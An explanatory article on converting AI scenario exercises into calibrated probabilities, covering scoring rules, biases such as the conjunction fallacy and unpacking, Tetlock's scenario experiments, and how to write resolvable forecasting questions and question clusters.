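# Turning AI scenarios into calibrated probabilities

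## Scenarios, probabilities and what calibration means

In a scenario exercise, people build, discuss or act out possible futures. Some exercises produce a written story or a workshop report, and others are role-play games in which players act as ministers and company heads. The resulting scenario describes a course of future events without giving it a probability. A forecaster chooses an event, a date and a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, then states how likely the event is.

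A recent example of the written kind is GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, five stories from the British government's Office for Science. Their titles are Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. GO-Science grouped them by whether AI progress slows, continues on trend or speeds up sharply, and distinguished them further by other uncertainties, such as how widely people adopt AI and how far nations cooperate. The official who introduced them said that "they are not predictions", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, published a similar set in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), which rates stalling, slowing, continuing and accelerating progress as all plausible. A reader could take "plausible" to mean a 25%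 chance for each, or 80% for one and the remaining 20% split among the others.

Playing a scenario out many times does not show how likely it is. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI futures, held over four years. It describes recurring patterns, including the destabilising effect of races between developers. But how often each outcome occurred in those games would depend on the rules and the players, and nobody knows how closely either resembles the real world.

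Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities from its users and scores them, has a forecast on the same subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, reports the site's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people). It was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, so the users of early 2026 thought AGI about as likely to arrive before 2033 as after it. The forecast uses the site's own definition of AGI, which sets a lower bar than many others.

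Sarma and colleagues advise planners to spend less effort on precise probabilities and more on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for. They point out that defence staffs plan for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that work on catastrophic AI risk has produced increasingly sophisticated scenarios but few ways of assigning them probabilities, and that this makes it hard to rank precautions or set thresholds. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because plausibility is enough to justify having a plan, but deciding how much to spend on it when another plan competes for the same money takes at least a rough probability.

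### Probability as a degree of belief

The probability that AGI will arrive is a degree of belief, because there are no past arrivals from which to calculate a frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the standard way to make this exact, using bets. Someone's degree of belief in an event is 20% if 20 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

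Such beliefs have to obey three rules. No probability is negative, something certain has probability 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another happens, is a ratio:

P(U|c) = P(U and c) / P(c), as long as P(c) is above zero.

Here U stands for the far outcome that a forecaster ultimately cares about and c for some earlier event that bears on it. U can come about in two incompatible ways, with c or without it, so P(U) is the sum of P(U and c) and P(U and not c). Rewriting each part with the ratio above gives the formula on which most of the later methods rest:

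P(U) = P(c)P(U|c) + P(not c)P(U|not c)

Suppose U is a binding treaty that limits AI training by 2040, and c is an AI accident that kills at least a hundred people by 2030. (The figures are invented.) A forecaster gives the accident 25%, the treaty 50% if the accident happens, and the treaty 10% if it does not. Her probability for the treaty must be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2, or 20%.

If someone asked her about the treaty directly and she answered 35%, her numbers would be incoherent, meaning they would break the rules of probability. The usual argument against incoherence is that an incoherent person will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the simplest case, in which someone assigns 51% to an event and 51% to its opposite, spends $1.02 on two bets that each pay $1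 if won, and is certain to collect only $1.

The treaty forecaster's mistake is harder to see, but it loses her money in the same way. At her own prices, she buys the treaty bet for 35 cents. She then sells two conditional bets on the treaty, one for 50 cents that counts only if the accident happens and one for 10 cents that counts only if it does not. She refunds whichever is void, and the other cancels any payout on the bet she bought. She is now up 15 cents if there is an accident and down 25 cents if there is none. Finally, she sells for 10 cents a bet that pays 40 cents if the accident happens, which is fair at her 25%. This leaves her down 15 cents in both cases, which equals the gap between 35% and 20%.

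Beliefs are coherent if they are consistent with each other, but coherent beliefs can still be absurd. Someone who gives a fantasy a 99.9% chance of being true and a 0.1% chance of being false is coherent. Testing whether beliefs match the world requires comparing them with what actually happens.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated, in the definition that the statistician Dawid (1982) gives in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, if the events she rates at 30% happen 30% of the time in the long run, and likewise for every other number she uses. The check is to group past forecasts by the probability stated and compare each group with what happened. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, did this at the US Weather Bureau for 85 rain forecasts:

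| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

The forecasts were informative, since rain became more common as the stated chance rose. But the stated chances were too high, and when forecasters were nearly certain of rain, it rained only about half the time. A user who knew this could correct for it by reading "90%" as "50%". Dawid describes such adjustment as a common suggestion, though it needs a long record.

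Calibration alone is a weak standard. Dawid's example is a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Good forecasts are also sharp, meaning they are close to 0% or 100% when the evidence allows. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

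The Brier score rewards both qualities. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared differences for both possible answers, so it ran from 0 to 2 and its values are double the modern ones. In his worked example of ten forecasts, with rain on three days, the forecasters scored 0.19, or 0.095 on today's scale. Saying 30% every day would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on today's scale. The forecasters did better because they told wet days from dry ones.

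Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion. Suppose someone believes an event has a 20% chance. If she says so, she expects a score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If she says 5%, perhaps to sound cautious, she expects 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.1825. In general, her expected score is 0.16 plus the squared difference between the probability she states and the one she believes, so overstating or understating her belief makes it worse. Gneiting and Raftery call a score with this property strictly proper, which is the standard term.

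Scoring people by the plain gap instead of the squared gap looks just as reasonable, but it loses this property, because the same forecaster would expect her best score from saying 0%. The table shows her expected score under three rules, with lower scores better in all three.

| She believes 20% and says | Brier score | Log score (as a penalty) | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | infinite | 0.20 |
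| 5% | 0.183 | 0.640 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

The log score, the other common strictly proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. If an event occurs, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.01% get Brier scores of 0.98 and almost exactly 1, but log penalties of 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who gave it 0% gets an infinite log penalty, which no later success can offset. The choice of rule therefore matters for questions about catastrophe, where the dispute may well be between 1% and 0.01%.

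A score is also hard to interpret unless you know which questions were forecast. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Someone forecasting the weather in a desert can score better than a more skilled forecaster in Scotland, because desert weather is easier to predict.

### Why rare events hide mistakes

Checking calibration takes many outcomes, and low probabilities need the most. If fifty unrelated events each have a true chance of 5%, the probability that none of them happens is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or 7.7%. In that case, a forecaster who said 1% every time would look better calibrated than one who correctly said 5%.

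If exactly one of the fifty events happens, the forecaster who said 1% still scores better than the one who said 5%, with an average Brier score of 0.0197 against 0.0205. The log score ranks them the same way. Zero or one events will happen in about 28% of such sets, and in all of those the forecaster whose probabilities are five times too low scores better.

Adding questions helps slowly, and it takes ninety to push the chance of seeing no event below 1%. Seismologists forecast rarer events and need far more data. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) tests how well scores separate rival forecasts when the true probability is 0.1%, using between 2,000 and 20,000 cases. It advises checking, before looking at any results, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. Good calibration on ordinary questions does not make up for a lack of data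 on rare events. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) explains that the usual definitions of calibration do not guarantee reliability for extreme events.

The arithmetic above also assumes that the fifty questions are independent. Questions about AI tend to be correlated, since one surprising jump in capability could settle a dozen of them at once, so fifty of them provide much less evidence than fifty independent questions would.

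### A borrowed track record

Forecasts about advanced AI have a deeper problem than small samples. The most important questions are few, will not resolve for a long time, and often concern events that can happen only once. Sarma and colleagues note that there are "no resolved forecasts" of AGI, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. They also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

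Other industries have had a way to deal with this problem. Jackson and colleagues describe the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident by breaking it into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining them. The method requires engineers to list in advance the ways a reactor can fail. Nobody can yet write a complete list for general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings.

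The remaining option is to judge forecasters by their record on other questions. A forecaster earns trust on questions that close within months or a few years, such as whether an AI system will pass a given score on a standard exam by a given date, and others then extend that trust to her forecast of when AI will match human intelligence. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this is safe, because a person can be well calibrated on precise, short-term questions and poorly calibrated on vague, long-term ones. There is little evidence on how far the skill carries over. A good short-term record is therefore a reason to prefer one forecaster over another, but a poor reason to treat her 5% as if it were as reliable as a weather forecaster's.

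The methods come mainly from two periods. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method, which puts questions to an anonymous panel in rounds. Cross-impact analysis, which estimates how each event changes the chances of the others, grew out of it later in the 1960s. Large forecasting tournaments date from 2011, when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a contest in which teams competed on the accuracy of their probabilities. Forecasters who combine these tools today start with the scenario and people's reactions to it. They turn parts of it into questions with dates and rules for settling them, and pick out the early signs that would most change a belief about the far outcome. After a panel or a tournament supplies the probabilities, they make them coherent and ask what would follow if the scenario came true. Near the end, they combine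 many people's answers into one number, which they may not be able to score for years.

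## How working through a scenario changes the probability people give it

People who spend a day working through a scenario often change the probabilities they give. Part of the change may be learning, because the scenario can show them a route to an outcome that they had overlooked. Another part may come only from the scenario's detail. Each added event should make a scenario less likely, since it is one more thing that has to happen, but people often judge a more detailed scenario to be more likely.

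### Why a detailed story feels likely

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

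To test whether students were reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", Tversky and Kahneman had a new group rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes little sense. Even so, 82% rated the feminist bank teller higher. When students chose which statement to bet on, 56% picked the feminist bank teller, though that bet could never do better than the other. Statistical training helped, since only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error on the rating scale. Knowledge of the subject did not help, as practising physicians who ranked a patient's likely symptoms made the same mistake 91% of the time on average.

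In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman ran a version much closer to scenario work, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though a suspension could also happen without an invasion.

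Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the analysts were asked for P(U and c), the probability that the invasion and the suspension both happen, but found it more natural to think about P(U|c), the probability of a suspension after an invasion. That number is much higher, and it raised their estimates. The error depends heavily on the link between the two events. In a survey question about a randomly chosen man, 58% of students thought it more likely that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the question was about the heart attack of one man and the age of another, unrelated man. Scenario writers work hard to make each event lead to the next, so they create the kind of link that produces the error.

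Suppose a story about the treaty in the previous section has five steps: a serious AI accident, a public outcry, a summit, an agreed text and enough ratifications. Each step seems likely, at 80%. If the steps are independent, the probability that every step so far has happened is 64% after two steps, 51% after three, 41% after four and 33% after all five. The same multiplication works for dependent steps if each 80% is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If each 80% is instead the chance of a step regardless of the others, the probability of all five could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how much the steps tend to happen together.

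The 33% covers only that one route to a treaty. A treaty could also happen without any accident, so a low probability for the story doesn't imply a low probability for the treaty. People who multiply probabilities along a long chain of events sometimes forget this and end up too sceptical of the outcome.

Scenarios also make it easy to overlook outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. A plan with ten independent steps, each 95% likely to succeed, fails 40% of the time, but no single story covers most of those failures. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible, but warned that using them as the main way to assess probabilities could be "highly misleading".

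### Splitting an outcome into named parts

People can also inflate a probability without adding any conditions to it, just by listing the forms the outcome might take. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The probability of H as against its alternative A is then

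P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support. Splitting H into named parts, which they call unpacking, generally raises its total support. Suppose "a serious AI accident by 2030" has a support of 2 in someone's mind and "no serious accident" has 6. (The numbers are invented.) She will say 25%. Now ask her about an accident in a hospital, a power grid, a bank or anywhere else. If those four parts have supports of 1, 1, 0.5 and 1.5, the total is 4, and she will say 40%, although she has learned nothing about AI. Splitting up "no serious accident" would lower her answer.

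Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the idea in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. They gave 52 expert physicians the case of a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%.

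The excess disappears when there are only two possibilities. Medical students who judged the same man's chance of surviving his hospital stay said 78% on average, and others who judged his chance of dying there said 21%, a total of 99%. Support theory predicts this because neither possibility has been split into more specific ones. Answers to a yes-or-no question can therefore look coherent and still differ from answers to a detailed question about the same outcome.

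Listing possibilities can usefully remind people of ones they had forgotten, but it can also just draw attention to them. Listing them affects actions as well as judgments. When Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to medical students, 20% recommended a brain scan if the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% did if it also mentioned several rarer conditions.

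Adding detail can also make an event seem less likely. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found this effect in six studies, especially when the details were already easy to bring to mind. They suggest that a longer description is harder to take in, and people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. Scenarios about AI probably inflate probabilities most when they describe routes the reader has never considered, which is also when she has most to learn from them.

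### Tetlock's scenario experiments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for almost twenty years for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who draw on many small ideas and change their minds more easily. Foxes were the better forecasters. Tetlock then had experts work through scenarios, a method that consultants sell as a way to make people more open-minded.

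One exercise was about whether Canada would break up, around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, and another was about the Japanese economy. As Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the Canadian exercise replaced the simple question with a tree of possibilities. Experts gave a probability to each combination of whether the separatist party won elections, how the referendum went, whether there was an economic downturn and how bitter relations became. Their probabilities had added up to 100% on the simple question, but on the branched version their totals averaged 158%, and the foxes' reached 209%.

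According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, working through scenarios affected specialists more than people judging outside their field, and the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stay the same. Foxes were also affected more than hedgehogs, who tended to dismiss odd possibilities out of hand. Most AI scenarios describe large changes, and many of their readers are open-minded specialists, so their audience closely resembles the group that did worst.

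Tetlock then asked the experts to bring their totals back to 100%. Hedgehogs mostly returned to the probabilities they had started with. Foxes stayed closer to the proportions they had reached during the exercise, and Collins reports that this left them no more accurate than the hedgehogs. The table illustrates why with invented numbers for one expert whose total has risen to 158%.

| Outcome | Before | After the exercise | Divided by 1.58 | First total kept |
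|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 80% | 79% | 50% | 80% |
| Breaks up after a referendum | – | 32% | 20% | 8% |
| Breaks up after an economic crisis | – | 28% | 18% | 7% |
| Breaks up some other way | – | 19% | 12% | 5% |
| All forms of break-up | 20% | 79% | 50% | 20% |

Dividing the numbers by their total makes them add up to 100%, but break-up has risen from 20% to 50% only because it now has three lines and staying together has one. The last column keeps the original 20% and divides it among the three break-up lines. That is the better default, but if the exercise revealed a route to break-up that the expert had overlooked, the 20% should rise.

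Tetlock's evidence that scenarios harmed accuracy is weaker than his evidence that they harmed coherence. The economist Bryan Caplan notes that the exercises led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen (Econlib, 2006). But Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. Had a few more of them voted yes, experts who had raised their probability of a break-up might have looked right, though the 158% total would still have been a mistake.

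### Scenarios as a cure for overconfidence

Large organisations adopted scenario planning for a different reason, to stop managers from being too sure of a single forecast. The oil company Shell made the method famous by responding well to the 1973 oil crisis. Schoemaker (1993) argued that people are overconfident and also find detailed stories too believable, so a planner can use the second bias to counteract the first. A manager who is sure that profit margins will stay between 8% and 12% may widen that range after working through a believable story that ends at 4%.

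Schoemaker's experiments supported this. Business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margin or market share after they had used scenarios. However, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that there was no control group. The students might therefore have widened their ranges after any second look at the question. Wider ranges are also an improvement only for people whose first ranges were too narrow.

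In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then forecast quantities such as world population over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and reading two did not lower confidence. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* found that people who saw a second, opposing scenario made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the first, and were more confident in them, than people who saw only the first.

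One plausible reason for the disagreement is who wrote the scenarios. In several experiments, people became less confident when they made up their own alternatives and more confident when they were given finished stories. Someone who invents a story in which she is wrong has to find the weak points in her own view, but a reader can easily follow a polished narrative such as *AI 2027* without doing that.

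Phadnis and colleagues tested working experts on real decisions in workshops for American transport agencies. Shippers, carriers and planners judged whether to build particular roads, railways and ports for the next thirty years. Each expert gave recommendations a few days beforehand, spent a morning on one scenario, and discussed all the scenarios in the afternoon. Between the first questionnaire and the last, 55% of the judgments changed at a state transport department and 69% at an ocean port. Average confidence hardly changed, and at the port it went from 0.811 to 0.814.

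Phadnis and colleagues found that experts became more favourable to an investment if it did well in the scenario they were given, and less favourable if it did badly. They also came to prefer flexible investments, which suggests that they had learned something general about uncertainty. The workshops had no control group, and the experts rated their confidence in a recommendation rather than the probability of an event.

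The strongest evidence for scenarios comes from a randomised trial in the first year of the IARPA forecasting tournament (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Some forecasters got about 45 minutes of scenario training, others got the same amount of probability training, and others got none. Scenario training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. Among people working alone, the average Brier score for forecasts made in a question's first week was 0.22 with no training, 0.205 with scenario training and 0.20 with probability training, on the modern scale. The scenario course encouraged people to imagine more futures, but it also warned them against overpredicting change and against giving a set of alternatives probabilities that add up to more than 100%, so it already included a remedy for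 the problem Tetlock found. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the gain may not carry over to questions about 2040.

Both kinds of result can be explained if a story mainly shifts probability towards whatever it describes. A story about something a person didn't expect widens her range and makes her less sure, while one about something she already half believed makes her surer. When she judges many stories one at a time, she gives each some extra probability, and the total goes over 100%.

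### Role-play games

In a game, players also have to respond to other people's decisions. In Intelligence Rising, teams of players represent governments and AI companies. Each round, they choose what to research, which policies to adopt and whether to cooperate, and facilitators decide the consequences. Drawing on facilitators' observations, Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted not only the danger of races but also that players often reached international agreements that were then hard to keep, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that a sudden crisis could change the course of a game.

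Organisers can learn from a game how moves interact, including reactions that a forecaster working alone might never think of. Players also get practice. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, which presents joint work by RAND and Metaculus, describes scenario planning as a way for policymakers to rehearse trade-offs. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for difficult scenarios often produces plans that also work in milder ones, so a game can be worth playing even if its story is improbable.

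The share of games that end a certain way depends on the game's rules. If a game has five rounds, and the facilitator rolls a six-sided die each round with a one meaning an AI accident, an accident will occur in about 60% of games. With a ten-sided die, it would be 41%. Playing 400 games would measure the 60% precisely, but that figure would still be a result of the designer's choices.

In a real game, the assumptions are harder to see because many of them are in the facilitator's head. The players are a selected group. They have a few hours to make decisions that would take governments months, and they can't lose an election or go bankrupt if they choose badly. Every session begins from a situation the organisers picked, so even a perfectly realistic game would estimate only the chance of an ending given that starting point.

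None of the experiments described above used games, so it is uncertain how much playing one shifts people's probabilities. But a player who has spent an afternoon failing to stop a war has a vivid story in mind, so at least some of the same inflation is likely.

### Keeping the probabilities honest

The simplest precaution is to ask for probabilities before anyone sees the material, then ask the same questions afterwards. Phadnis and colleagues collected their first answers two to five days ahead. Participants whose answers change should write down why. Realising that a company could train the model abroad is a good reason to change a forecast, but being able to picture the scenario is a poor one.

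If there are several scenarios, organisers can assign people to them at random and compare the groups. Suppose those who worked on a story about an accident give the treaty 30%, and those who worked on a story about steady progress give it 18%. Because people were assigned at random, the 12-point gap comes from the stories if the groups are large enough. An organiser who had run only the accident story might have mistaken 30% for a considered judgment.

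Participants should also have a "none of these" option, because a reader who divides 100% among GO-Science's five scenarios implicitly gives every other future zero. People tend to give this option too little probability. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford to diagnose a young woman with abdominal pain, and told them that she had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%. Doctors who saw two named diagnoses gave "none of the above" 50%. Others saw the same list with three more diagnoses, which the first group's "none of the above" had included, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%.

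The doctors' answers also show that making alternatives sum to 100% doesn't guarantee consistent estimates. Both groups followed that rule, but the average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For a scenario exercise, this means describing the dull futures as fully as the dramatic ones, or giving every future a single sentence.

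It also helps to work from the top down. A forecaster first divides 100% between treaty and no treaty, then divides the treaty's share among the ways it could come about, and revisits the first split only if she finds a route she had missed. This keeps the numbers coherent but may not make them less overconfident. Some earlier research suggested that people become less overconfident when they give a probability to every possible outcome, but Hu and Simmons (2019), in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, argue that design flaws in those studies make their results hard to interpret.

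## Turning a scenario into questions that can be settled

Asking people for probabilities before and after an exercise works only if someone can later check the answers. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) applies the clairvoyance test, under which a person who could see the future perfectly should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes this test, but "Will I fall in love?" does not.

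Most sentences in scenarios are also too vague to settle. An invented but typical example is: "By the end of the decade, a serious AI accident has turned the public against the technology." Two clairvoyants could see the same 2030 and disagree about whether this had happened, because the sentence doesn't specify how many deaths make an accident serious or how anyone would know that AI was to blame.

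### Choosing which claims to ask about

A forecaster starts by listing everything that happens in the scenario. The accident sentence contains three claims: an accident happens, public opinion sours, and the accident is the reason. Accident reports and opinion polls can settle the first two. The third is a claim about cause, which a forecaster can only approximate by estimating the change in opinion twice, once assuming the accident happens and once assuming it doesn't.

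A full scenario may yield dozens of claims, but many of them would also come true in other scenarios. Suppose a reader thinks a rapid-progress scenario and a slow-progress scenario are equally likely. She puts the chance that AI companies will spend more on data centres in 2028 than in 2026 at 80% in the rapid scenario and 70% in the slow one. If they do spend more, her probability for the rapid scenario rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or 53%. Another claim has a 60% chance in the rapid scenario and 10% in the slow one, and if it comes true, her probability rises to 86%. The second claim makes a better question, even though it is less likely to come true.

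People who expect different scenarios may still give the same answer to a question meant to tell those scenarios apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect higher scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. But it points out that someone can expect human-level AI to take decades because she thinks benchmarks measure progress towards it poorly. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for much longer timelines. People who disagree in this way could forecast identical scores, so a better question for them would be about what high-scoring systems go on to do, such as how much paid work they take over.

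### Writing the rules

The accident claim now needs a threshold, a date and a source. With a threshold of one death, the answer would almost certainly be yes, because a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The answer would almost certainly be no at 10,000 deaths, but it is less certain at 100. The accident has to happen by the end of 2030, but official investigations often take more than a year, so the deadline for evidence should be later. The rules should also specify whose finding counts, since newspapers will blame AI for many things.

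The writer then tries to break the draft by inventing awkward cases. Some produce a false yes, where the rules are met but the thing the scenario describes has not happened. An airliner crashes after an engine fire, for example, and investigators list maintenance-scheduling software as the ninth of eleven contributing factors. Other cases produce a false no. A faulty dosing system kills 300 patients in sixty hospitals over several months, but never more than ten in one place, so a rule about a single accident would miss it. After a few rounds of this, the question might read:

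> Will an error by a machine-learning system accidentally kill at least 100 people between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030? The answer is yes if, by 31 December 2032, an official accident investigator, a court or a public inquiry in any country finds that the deaths would probably not have occurred without the error. Otherwise the answer is no. Deaths from the same error count together, wherever they occur. Deliberate attacks do not count. If official findings conflict, three judges named in advance decide by majority.

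The last check is whether the probability is close to 0% or 100%. If it is, forecasters will mostly agree and learn little from the answer, unless it surprises everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) offers a rough guide. The institute asked AI experts about a broader event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031. The question above excludes attacks and costly accidents with few deaths, and it requires an official finding, so a forecaster might start nearer 5%. At that probability, an organiser with room for only a few questions might lower the threshold to 25 deaths.

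### Rules that meet an awkward event

The same survey asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the suspension did not count because the models had already been released. It would have counted under a vaguer scenario such as "governments begin to block powerful models".

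The ruling followed the rules, and some forecasters had chosen late dates because they expected governments to regulate the use of AI but not its release. But a planner who wanted to know about any kind of government intervention needed a separate question about restrictions after release.

An earlier question from the same panel has the opposite weakness, because the event could clearly happen and still not count in time. The panel is LEAP, a survey the institute has repeated since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. The answer is no unless there is a credible report from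 the Clay institute. If people did the work with AI's help, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and probably could not have been done without AI.

The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The Clay institute's prize rules require publication and then a two-year wait. If an AI system found a correct proof in 2026 and the institute made no statement before the end of 2027, the first of the three questions could resolve as no. Naming a second acceptable source would have removed that risk.

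### Question clusters

Even a well-written question covers only a sliver of a scenario. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore propose clusters, meaning sets of near-term questions that together track a distant future. They start from four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, in which the country is triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding. Their sample cluster for the triumphant one has three questions:

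- Will China control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020?
- Will its economy grow by more than 10% in 2023?
- When will its state broadcaster have a bigger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America?

If forecasters raised the probability on the island question from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know, but that change alone should not settle whether China will be triumphant. If the forecasts for every question in the cluster moved the same way, planners might need a new strategy. They would get the warning early, because forecasts can move before anything happens. Scoblic and Tetlock want the questions in a cluster to be diverse, so that no single sign has too much influence, and they favour questions whose answers could disprove the scenario.

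Their growth question would have failed the last check above. China's economy last grew by more than 10% in 2010, so even a country on its way to triumph had almost no chance of doing so in 2023, and we learn very little from a "no". A threshold of about 5% would have made the answer more informative.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of the idea with about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students. The researchers wrote three scenarios for 2025, broke each one into predictors such as rising tension between the United States and China, and found measurable quantities for each predictor. The forecasters predicted those quantities, and the researchers compared the forecasts with a projection of past trends (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020, *Future Indices*).

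They calculated a "trend departure" by dividing the gap by the projection's confidence interval, the range within which past data suggest the figure should fall. For 2021, the crowd expected trade between the two countries to be $142 billion below the trend, and the interval was $156 billion, which gives a departure of 0.9. Visas for Chinese nationals of exceptional ability scored 1.1, unfavourable American opinion of China 0.5 and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace 0, so the average for rising tension was 0.6. The table shows all five predictors and whether the crowd's forecast counted for or against each scenario.

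| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising US–China tension | 0.6 | for | against | for |
| Rising defence spending on AI research | 0.2 | for | against | for |
| Rising commercial spending on AI research | 0.2 | against | for | for |
| Rising skilled migration | −0.3 | for | against | not used |
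| Rising remote tech work | 5.2 | against | for | not used |

Page and colleagues judged from these results that the two scenarios in which tension rises were nearly tied. They did not add up the numbers for each scenario, because doing so would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting the predictors. The totals show that they were right. If "for" counts as plus and "against" as minus, Domestic & Securitized gets −4.3, Tense Economic-Security Balance gets 1.0 and Virtually Integrated gets the highest total, 4.3, even though Page and colleagues thought the world was moving away from it. That result depends on one measure, job advertisements for remote software engineers in the first year of the pandemic.

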